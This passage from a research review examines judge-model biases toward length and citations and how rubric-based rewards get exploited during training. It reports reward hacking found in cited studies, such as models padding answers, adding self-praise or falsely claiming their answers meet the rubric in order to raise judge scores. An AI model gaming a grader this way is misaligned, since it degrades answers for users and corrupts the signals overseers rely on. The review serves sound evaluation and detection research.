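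Hwang and colleagues provide better evidence for testing each quality separately. When experts chose their questions, the judge's coverage scores matched the experts' overall preferences on only 25% of pairs, but their ratings of coverage on 58%. A coverage score can therefore measure coverage reasonably well and still be a poor predictor of which report an expert would choose.

### Reports written to please the judge

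How well a judge model matches experts can depend heavily on the kinds of report in the test. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected about 3,000 expert comparisons of literature reviews written by nine AI systems and by people. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but Qwen3-235B, judging 500 of the comparisons, ranked them eighth out of ten.

The published ratings show that the judge and the experts nonetheless ordered the nine AI systems almost identically, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped (Kendall's tau of 0.89). Leaving the human drafts out of a validation study would therefore have made the judge look excellent. A second judge might not have helped, since DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with Qwen on about 75% of the overall comparisons. Giving Qwen examples of expert decisions raised its rank correlation with the experts from 0.47 to 0.79, but experts must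 first have judged suitable examples.

In this case, the unfamiliar reports were ones that the judge scored too low. Training creates the opposite problem, because it makes a model write more of whatever the judge scores too high. The lenient judge from the invented example is right about all ten criteria for report A but wrong about two of the ten for B. If a validation set contains 19 reports like A and one like B, the judge agrees with the experts on 198 of 200 verdicts, or 99%.

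A developer might reasonably use that judge as the reward, and training would then favour reports like B. Once all the model's reports resemble B, agreement falls from 99% to 80%, although the judge has not changed, and every error raises the score. The 99% figure was correct for the reports the model wrote before this training.

The usual precautions in building a validation set can make a judge's errors harder to detect. The length limit in Liu and colleagues' benchmark would exclude a comparison between two reports if one were twice as long as the other. Removing cases where people completely contradicted the rubric score may also remove the judge's worst errors.

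For one of their six datasets, Chen and colleagues used four styles of prompt, including one that asked for misleading reports with superficial signs of authority and hidden logical flaws. The judges' average accuracy was lowest on this dataset, at 45%. The researchers suggest that realistic layouts and the mix of languages made it difficult, and the average doesn't separate those effects from the effect of the planted flaws. The misleading reports came from fixed prompts, not from a model trained against the judge for thousands of rounds.

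A more direct test is to have experts grade a model's output after training. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* included such output in its comparisons. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the experts' majority view 75.3% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4 did so only 50% of the time, so a developer relying on Claude could not have told whether the training had worked.

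## Whether graders favour long and heavily cited reports

A grader has a length bias if adding words to a report raises its score without making the report better, and a citation bias if adding citations does the same. Both are hard to demonstrate from correlations like Sharma and colleagues', because a better report may also need more words and citations.

The same ambiguity affects *RubricAtlas*, which compares ten research agents. Each one-unit increase in log length was associated with 9.2 more points from one judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 5.7 more from another, GPT-6-luna. If these are natural logarithms, a report twice as long scored about 6 points higher with the first judge and about 4 points higher with the second. *RubricAtlas* warns that this association doesn't show that length caused the higher scores.

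### A correlation that disappears within a group

*Caesar* (Liang, Meyerson and Miikkulainen, 2026) describes a research agent for creative questions and compares it with six others. Three were the research agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other three used the same companies' models with a single round of web search. Each agent answered five questions, and three judge models scored every answer three times for novelty, usefulness and surprise. The correlation between length and score was 0.47 across all the agents, but −0.13 among the research agents alone.

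This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship in pooled data vanishes or reverses within groups. Suppose the single-search agents write about 500 words and score 15 out of 30, while the research agents write about 3,000 words and score 21. Length and score will correlate strongly in the pooled data even if length makes no difference within either group.

Liang and colleagues conclude that their agent leads because of the quality of its content, but their correlations are weak evidence for that. The research agents wrote at most 20 full answers between them, and with so few, a measured correlation of −0.13 is compatible with a true one of 0.3 or more. The pooled figure may also contain some bias, because the claim that research agents write better answers is based on scores from the same judges.

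A second test limited every answer to 450 words, so no agent could win by writing much more than the others. Caesar still led, with 25.1 points out of 30 to the runner-up's 20.4, and the judges put it more than five points ahead of Google's research agent. But when 23 people compared length-matched summaries from Caesar and Google's agent, they chose Caesar in only 63 of 112 comparisons (56%), which could easily be chance. Removing differences in length doesn't guarantee that a judge will agree with people.

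Scores from some rubrics are almost unrelated to report length. Han and colleagues compared word counts with quality scores for 800 reports and found a correlation near zero. An overall correlation could hide a preference for long reports on some tasks and short ones on others, so they also calculated it separately for each of their 50 tasks, with 16 reports per task, and most of those correlations were weak too. This is evidence against a bias towards length, but if the weaker agents tended to write longer reports, such a bias could offset their lower quality and leave a correlation near zero.

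### Ways to separate length from quality

A regression can estimate the effect of length while holding other measured features constant. For votes between two reports, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength s. They can add any feature x of the reports, such as length:

log-odds that report 1 wins = (s₁ − s₂) + γ(x₁ − x₂)

The strengths account for whatever makes one system's reports better in general, and the coefficient γ measures how the feature itself is associated with winning. If γ is 0.2 and the systems are equally strong, a report that is one unit ahead on the feature wins 55% of the time. However, a regression can only adjust for what the researchers measured. If the longer reports are also more insightful and nobody measured insight, the estimated effect of length will include the effect of insight.

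*Play Favorites* (2025) studies how judges tend to favour text from their own model or model family. Because the effect of length can differ between judges, it adds a separate length term for each one. The judges' scores rose with length, but adding these terms hardly changed the estimates of favouritism, so length probably did not cause it.

Another approach is to compare only reports of similar length, as Liu and colleagues did in building their benchmark. This tests how well a judge chooses between reports of similar length, but not whether a difference in length would mislead it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) keeps pairs of unequal length and measures the judge's accuracy separately on pairs where the longer answer is the correct choice and pairs where the shorter one is. The length bias is the difference between the two accuracies, so a judge that is right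 on 85% of the first kind and 55% of the second has a bias of 30 points. If the correct choices come from people's votes, though, this measure misses any bias that the judge shares with the voters.

The most direct way to test whether a grader favours a feature is to change only that feature in a finished report, but edits often change several things at once. For example, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds one or two invented citations and some academic jargon to wrong answers, and also rewrites the right answers in a casual, hedged style. If a judge then chooses a wrong answer, the citations may not be the reason. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) controls for one such confounding feature, length, when it selects pairs to test for other biases, including the bias towards citations.

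### Citation count and citation diversity

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used regression to compare how citations relate to the choices of people and of judge models. Most of the data came from a voting platform introduced in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A researcher submits a question about the scientific literature, and the platform retrieves 30 extracts from papers. Two language models each write an answer from the same extracts, so neither can win by searching better. The researcher then votes for the better answer.

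The votes that Hou and colleagues used came from 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications. Zhao and colleagues had a second expert vote on 400 of the pairs, and the two experts agreed 82% of the time. The best judge model they tested, OpenAI's o3, agreed with the experts on 65% of a separate set of 2,000 pairs.

Hou and colleagues kept the 12,249 comparisons in which both answers had citations and the researchers chose a winner, and added 169 from ResearchQA, Yifei and colleagues' benchmark. Four open-weight models then judged every pair in both orders. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B are general models, while Skywork-Critic 70B is a version of Llama trained to judge. Unlike the human graders, the models could not look up the cited sources.

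Citation count is the number of citations in an answer. Citation diversity is the Shannon entropy of the sources,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers give a diversity of 2, and four citations to the same paper give 0. Eight citations spread evenly over four papers also give 2. Doubling the citations without changing how they are spread over the sources therefore raises the count but leaves diversity the same. Once the regression holds diversity constant, an effect of citation count mainly reflects how often an answer cites the same sources again.

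The regression uses mixed effects, meaning that some coefficients are the same for all the data (fixed effects) and others vary between groups (random effects). The groups include the model that wrote each answer and the subject of the question. Each model has its own baseline, so heavy citation is less likely to look like an advantage just because a strong model cites heavily. Ranking the models by these baselines gives much the same order as SciArena's leaderboard, with a correlation of 0.92. The regression also accounts for the age of the sources, the length of the answer, and unique content, the share of an answer's content that the other answer lacks.

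The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on a feature grows by one standard deviation. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| SciArena | Citation diversity | Citation count | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 | +4.2* |
| Llama | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* | +11.3* |
| Gemma | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* | +13.5* |
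| Qwen | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* | +18.0* |
| Skywork | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 | +9.2* |

The researchers preferred answers that drew on more sources but cited them less often. They also preferred answers with more unique content, and showed no clear preference for length once the regression accounted for that. Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured longer answers by 9 to 11 points. This is better evidence of bias than a raw correlation, because the regression accounted for unique content and the researchers, voting on the same answers, didn't share the preference.

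All four judges also favoured diverse citations about three to four times as strongly as the researchers did. The judges had no access to the cited papers, so they couldn't check whether the additional sources were any good. They agreed much less about citation count. Skywork heavily penalised higher counts, while Gemma and Qwen showed no clear effect. A developer who replaced Qwen with Skywork would therefore change what an agent in training is rewarded for, even if both judges agreed equally well with people overall.

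Hou and colleagues added a sentence telling the judges to ignore length, and each judge still made the same choice at least 97% of the time. They did not re-estimate the length effect with this instruction, but changing at most 3% of decisions is too little to remove a length effect as large as Llama's, Gemma's or Qwen's. Asking the judges to reason step by step changed more decisions, up to 16% for Gemma.

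On ResearchQA, people again preferred more diverse citations (+11.7 points) and fewer of them (−6.5), but they also strongly preferred longer answers (+21.4). Llama, Gemma and Qwen favoured length by only 6 to 11 points. Compared with human preferences, these judges reward length too much on SciArena and too little on ResearchQA.

Length alone may not explain the 21-point effect. All the ResearchQA answers came from two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and this regression has no separate baseline for each model. If the model that people preferred also wrote longer answers, the estimated effect of length would include some of the effect of that model's other strengths. The estimate is also imprecise because it is based on only 169 comparisons, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to 29 points.

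### Search Arena's opposite result

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Search Arena* that people favour answers with more citations, even when the cited pages don't support the text. Their platform let members of the public put any question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer, and it collected about 12,000 votes. The table compares the platforms, using Bradley–Terry coefficients from each platform's original paper.

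| | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | General public | Mostly trained researchers |
| Questions | Everyday requests, from shopping to current events | Scientific literature |
| Sources | Each system runs its own search | Both models get the same 30 extracts |
| More citations | +0.209 | +0.039 |
| More supporting citations | +0.29 | +0.155 |
| More irrelevant citations | +0.27 | −0.154 (includes contradicting citations) |
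| Longer answer | +0.334 | +0.141 |

Between two equally strong systems, a coefficient of 0.209 means that an answer one unit ahead on citations wins about 55% of the time. The same lead on SciArena wins 51% of the time. (The units are normalised differences between the two answers, so they are only roughly comparable across platforms.)

SciArena's small positive coefficient for citation count seems to conflict with the negative effect that Hou and colleagues found in votes from the same platform. The results probably differ because Hou and colleagues used extra controls, including one for source diversity. Citing a new source raises both citation count and diversity, so without a diversity term, the coefficient for count combines voters' preference for new sources with their dislike of repeated ones. Length also has a positive coefficient in Zhao and colleagues' analysis, but its effect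 is indistinguishable from zero once a regression accounts for unique content.

Search Arena's coefficient of 0.209 for citation count probably also reflects other differences between answers. Longer answers tend to have more citations, and the coefficient appears to come from a regression without a term for length. Miroyan and colleagues do adjust their ranking of systems for length, citation count and type of source together, which brings the systems' scores closer together. Citation count may also reflect better searching. Systems that retrieved more material cited more sources, and in one of two product lines, the version that retrieved more won significantly more often. Better searching can't explain the result on SciArena, where systems share the same extracts.

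But differences in controls can't explain the whole gap. The coefficients in the table come from similar regressions, and Search Arena's is still about five times SciArena's. The voters and their questions probably matter too. On Search Arena, citation count had its largest effect on requests for analysis and no significant effect on requests for practical guidance. The effect of length was less than half as large on factual questions as on the whole dataset.

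The most worrying result is that supporting and irrelevant citations had nearly equal coefficients on Search Arena. Miroyan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare claims with the cited pages in about 800 conversations. They suggest that the mere presence of citations may influence users. The similarity may be partly because answers with more claims tend to have more citations of both kinds. For some of the "irrelevant" citations, the claim also went only slightly beyond the source, and a user would have to open the page and read closely to notice. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

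The researchers who chose between answers on SciArena did distinguish good citations from bad ones, although there too a language model, o4-mini, decided which citations were good. The researchers knew the literature, and the answers they compared were based on the same extracts, which probably made a misused source easier to notice.

### Adding citations to a finished answer

Votes can't show how adding citations to the same answer would have changed people's judgement of it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* by showing people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and others random. People reported significantly more trust in answers with citations, even random ones. Trust was lower among people who checked the citations, but this may be because people who already doubted an answer were more likely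 to check.

The experiment supports Miroyan and colleagues' interpretation, since random citations could not have made the answers better. But trusting an answer isn't the same as preferring it to another, and someone skimming a short answer may behave differently from an expert grading a report.

Judge models are harder to fool with citations than this result might suggest. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tried to raise scores by adding genuine references to the end of finished answers. A more elaborate version added five to seven references chosen to match the judge GPT-4's own answers to the same questions. The judge was largely unaffected, and often called the references unnecessary and lowered the score because of them. However, these were general assistant tasks, where a list of references may look out of place, whereas a judge would expect one in a research report.

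References can have more influence when a judge is deciding whether an answer is true. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added appeals to authority to wrong answers. The judges' accuracy stayed fairly stable when they predicted which answer people preferred, and it rose by 8% on one dataset, perhaps because the appeal prompted them to re-examine the answer. They were more easily swayed on factual questions. *Belief in Authority* (2026) objects that artificially inserted cues like these are unrealistic. An agent under training pressure would probably learn to add references that fit the text better.

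Hou and colleagues made a more realistic edit, damaging the reference list of one answer in each ResearchQA pair and leaving its text unchanged. Scrambling the words in the titles or changing the publication years made the judges 6 to 20 points less likely to choose that answer. The references therefore affected the judges' choices, but the size of the penalty didn't match how serious or obvious the fault was. Every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, which no real reference could have.

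Shuffling the links, so that each title pointed to another work's page, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that removing every web address made little difference. A wrong link is worse than a wrong year for a reader trying to check a claim, but these judges couldn't open the pages.

### Which graders would favour B and C

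Reports B and C are longer than A and have more citations and more sources. If each report spreads its citations as evenly as possible over its sources, citation diversity is about 3.5 for A and 4.8 for B and C. Much of the text in B and C does not appear in A, so it counts as unique content.

Judges like Llama, Gemma and Qwen would therefore tend to favour B and C for their length, diversity and unique content, with little or no penalty for the extra citations. Skywork is harder to predict, because it rewards diversity and unique content but strongly penalises a high citation count, so these effects would offset each other. Search Arena's voters would probably lean towards B and C too. SciArena's researchers had weaker preferences on all these features, so they would be the most likely to choose A. These predictions cover only direction, because the regressions describe typical differences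 between pairs of answers, and a report padded to twice its length may be well outside that range.

The features in these regressions can't separate B from C very well. SciArena's researchers would hold B's unsupported citations against it, but they would count C's supported, irrelevant citations in its favour, as a citation-support check does.

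## What happens to answers when a model is trained on a rubric score

A grader's biases matter most in training, because training can shift the model's answers to suit them. Mahmoud and colleagues (2026), at Scale AI, trained a model on ordinary rubrics and looked for the point where its score diverged from the quality of its answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a chosen bias to the reward, so they knew in advance what the model could exploit.

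Both studies trained models on answering questions and following instructions rather than on full research reports. The models did not search for sources or cite them, and Mahmoud and colleagues capped each answer at 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The results show how a rubric reward can affect a model's writing, but not how often it has these effects on a research agent.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

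Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. For each subject, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, keeping everything else the same.

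They chose these judges by comparing several candidates with a panel of three frontier models: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-OSS-120B matched the panel's majority verdict on 92% of criteria. GPT-4o-mini matched it on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and mostly erred by passing criteria that the panel had failed. In science, it did this in 20% of its verdicts and made the opposite error in 4%. Developers still use judges like GPT-4o-mini because they are much cheaper to run.

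The panel also consists of language models, so the researchers checked it against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts. Its members had a macro-F1 of 0.79 to 0.81. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.80, so these labels give no reason to trust a panel member over it. The better argument for the panel is that its models come from three different companies, and that the researchers counted a credit as wrong only if all three models rejected it.

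### When the judge gives undeserved credit

Every 25 training steps, the researchers graded the model's answers to the same 300 test questions in each subject. They then calculated what they call the exploitation rate:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge passes it now but failed it 25 steps earlier. Suppose the model wrote report A at one checkpoint and report B at the next, and the lenient judge newly credits two criteria, one of them for the remark that maintenance costs "vary considerably". If the panel rejects both new credits, the exploitation rate is 100%, even though six of B's eight credits are sound. If the model wrote C instead, there would be no new credits to check, so the exploitation rate can't detect irrelevant padding.

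| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected about two-thirds of the new credit. When the researchers repeated this run with the larger 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5, the rate of unanimous rejection again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

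The exploitation rate can rise without the answers getting worse, because it also rises when real improvements run out. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. In science, it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then stayed roughly level. The training judge's score kept rising in both. So training with even the weak judge improved the answers in the first half of the run, but hardly improved them after that.

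Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score.

*Rubric Dropout* reports a steeper decline for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o-mini was again the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the stronger judge. In medicine, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In science, the score from Sonnet fell from 67.5% to about 46%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the paper also comes partly from Scale AI and shares an author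 with the earlier one.

### How the judges went wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from their four main runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's and the panel's explanations, then wrote a sentence on why the judge had failed. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three types. The examples here use the invented question about heat pumps.

| Error | Share | Example |
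|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the maintenance costs of a heat pump and a boiler, and the answer gives only the boiler's. |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks the answer to say that heat pumps lose efficiency in the cold, and the answer only recommends a backup heater. |
| Accepting a related idea or the general topic | 29.4% | The criterion asks for efficiency over a whole winter, and the answer gives it for one mild day. |

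The judges accepted partial answers even though they were told to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones would prevent this error, but it can change how much weight the subject gets.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of errors was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the errors reflect basic limits of rubric checking rather than one model's weaknesses. That may be right, but some of the uniformity could come from GPT-5.4, which described every case under instructions that assumed the training judge was wrong.

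### A stopping signal from the model itself

Grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten answers to each test question. They then calculate the probability that the same model assigns to each answer, first with the rubric in its instructions and then without it:

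gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with the rubric

The gap is normally negative, because the model is more likely to write these answers when it is given the rubric. For example, averages of −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it give a gap of −0.3. As the gap moves towards zero, the answers the model writes without the rubric become more like the ones it writes with it.

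Those answers are a good target by the panel's standards. Even the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it had the rubric, about twice the 0.38 that the model trained with the weak judge scored without it. The target's quality also stayed similar throughout training.

Within each of the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. The two peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or near the end of training. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap peaks, without using a panel.

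The benefit was small in these runs, though, because the panel's score had mostly levelled off and stopping late did little harm. Across the three model sizes trained with the weak medical judge, stopping where the training judge's score peaked lost 0.45% to 1.81% of the panel's score, while stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13%. A signal like this would be more useful in a run that collapses, as the science run in *Rubric Dropout* did.

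The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures how closely the model's answers resemble answers written for that rubric.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second failure in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 questions. It preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

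| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The trained model covered more of what the rubric asked for, but its answers were much less concise, less relevant and less accurate. Reports A and C would probably divide the judges less sharply. They tie on the ten presence criteria, but a judge without the rubric could mark C down for its digressions.

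The size of the reversal depends partly on what the researchers told the panel. For judging without a rubric, they told it to rate conciseness and relevance, among other qualities, and to score an answer that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. These instructions are sensible for medical advice, but they favour the untrained model's shorter answers, and the paper doesn't mention this as a limitation. The panel also had no sources to check, so its ratings of factual correctness depend on its three models' own knowledge.

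The same trained model showed a much weaker reversal on HealthBench, where its overall rating fell by 0.24 points. On the 718 questions where both ways of judging produced a majority winner, the panel without a rubric preferred the untrained model 57% of the time.

A more accurate training judge reduced the problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained model won 37.6% of the comparisons made without a rubric.

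### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics focused too much on what to include and too little on what to avoid. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical questions. Criteria about what to include carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about what to avoid, such as medically incorrect statements, carried 8.6%.

| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
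|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

When each change is multiplied by its weight, the gain on presence criteria added about 13 percentage points to the score, while the loss on absence criteria subtracted less than 0.2. Even if the model had failed every absence criterion after training, it would have lost only about four points, and its total score would still have gone up.

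The largest gain was on criteria for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where scores rose from 26% to 60%. A model can meet many of these criteria by adding a stock sentence. Scores on criteria that require a specific fact, which carry about half the weight, rose from 21% to 34%. This gain is harder to dismiss as padding because many of those facts would be useful to a patient.

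The imbalance is hard to avoid because rubric writers can list the facts a good answer needs, but not every way an answer might mislead or digress. HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. This fits its weaker reversal, but HealthBench also has different questions, and the researchers did not train on its rubrics.

They also tracked the same questions through training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect had almost no correlation with presence criteria, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims, each about as likely to be wrong as before. Meeting absence criteria had almost no correlation with length.

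Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and doesn't prove that the imbalance caused the decline. Retraining with a different balance would test this directly. They also acknowledge that the panel may share blind spots with the judges, and that they trained each configuration only once, so some differences between runs could be due to chance.

### Does adding up the criteria cause the reversal?

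*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the medical experiment with three training runs of Qwen3-4B. On HealthBench's question-specific criteria, the average score rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the patient, the average fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

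The paper attributes the decline to a reward that adds up the criteria, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only when the answer met a whole group of them. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the answers 42% shorter while still adding up the criteria raised it only to 27.1. Adding up the criteria therefore explains part of the decline, and length alone explains very little. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important faults, could account for much of the remaining two-thirds.

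A second experiment shows that the bad incentive exists before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and graded them again. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Removing an answer's main recommendation and adding one technical term could therefore raise its score. This is stronger evidence of the incentive than a correlation would be, because the researchers chose what to change.

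The reversal occurred in only some subjects. Two judge models compared answers without a rubric, and the table shows how often each preferred the untrained model's.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

Both judges thought that training had improved the writing, but they disagreed almost completely about science. The result for science depends heavily on which judge the researchers use, so a judge without a rubric is an unreliable standard too. It is unclear which of these subjects a research report most resembles. A patient with an urgent problem needs one decision, but someone who asks for a literature review often wants breadth. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes a similar point about ResearchQA, where ordinary rubric training did better than the grouped version.

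### Adding a known bias to the reward

With an ordinary judge, researchers have to infer which bias a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues built a training environment, CHERRL, in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge grades the answer against a rubric, and a second checks for a single irrelevant feature:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Rubric scores range from 0 to 1, so this is a very large bias. The four features were particular words or phrases (such as "empower"), a warm closing, praise for the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The model exploited the bonus in six of these eight settings.

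They date the start of exploitation to the step at which two measures have each passed a threshold: the gap between the reward and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers that have the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the most common starting step. Because the gap is half the share of answers that earn the bonus, this date shows when the feature spread rather than when quality fell. In the exploited runs, the rubric score then levelled off or fell while the reward kept rising.

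| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Particular words | step 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part format | step 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | not exploited | – |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | step 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | step 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | step 460 | 0.57 |
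| HealthBench | Three-part format | not exploited | – |

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the model already writes occasionally. Wang and colleagues think the two unexploited features were too rare on those tasks for the model to discover them in time.

They use the odds ratio to explain the order of the other six. For the first 60 steps, it compares the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that a poor one does. If 10% of good answers contain self-praise and 20% of poor ones do, the odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 4, and the ratio is 0.44. A feature with a high ratio tends to appear in answers that earn a high rubric score, so training reinforces it along with the good content. If the ratio is low, training on the rubric score discourages the feature at first.

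The table mostly fits this account, but it covers only six runs, and the researchers' additional tests fit less well. They repeated two of the settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. With both bonuses, the word feature on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the format feature on VerInstruct, so the model should have discovered the word feature later. It discovered the word feature much earlier, at step 133 compared with step 316 for the format feature with the smaller bonus, and at step 70 compared with step 262 with the larger one. The task and the initial frequency of the feature may matter as much as the odds ratio.

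Once exploitation began, most features spread quickly. The word feature on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% of answers in under 30 steps, but the format feature on VerInstruct took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. To find out why, the researchers told the untrained model to produce each feature. It succeeded 100% of the time with the words, 99% with the closing and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% with the format. The small model was slow to exploit the format because it couldn't reliably write it. A more capable model might not have this difficulty.

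Nobody has tested padding in CHERRL, but extra paragraphs and citations are easy for a model to produce and often appear in good reports. If the two explanations are right, a research agent would discover padding early in training and quickly come to use it across its reports.

### What the added bias cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained models on benchmarks without the bonus. They used IFBench, a test of instruction following, for the models trained on VerInstruct, and HealthBench for the others.

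| Training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No added bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Three-part format | 27.3 | – |
| Warm closing | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

All three exploited features left the model worse at following instructions than it was before training. On HealthBench, only self-praise left the model worse than before training, while the other two features removed most of the improvement that training would otherwise have brought.

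The damage didn't always appear on general tests. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to varied requests, the model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the one trained without a bias scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge shares some of the preferences the model had learned to satisfy.

Models can also learn to praise their own answers without an artificial bonus. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that was trained on ordinary rubrics and increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied them, even when the answers lacked the derivation or explanation the user had requested. To measure the effect on the score, the researchers regraded the flagged answers with a judge that had to quote supporting text for each content criterion.

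### Finding the onset in training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads a training log and estimates when exploitation began. The log contains the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall scores, but does not separate the bonus from the rubric score. The agent compares early and late answers, hypothesizes what changed, measures how common the change is at several training steps, and then narrows its search to the steps over which the change spreads.

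| Detector | Total error over six runs (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet | 269 | 0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus | 274 | 0 |
| Monitor that reads each step separately | 217, on the runs it detected | 3 |

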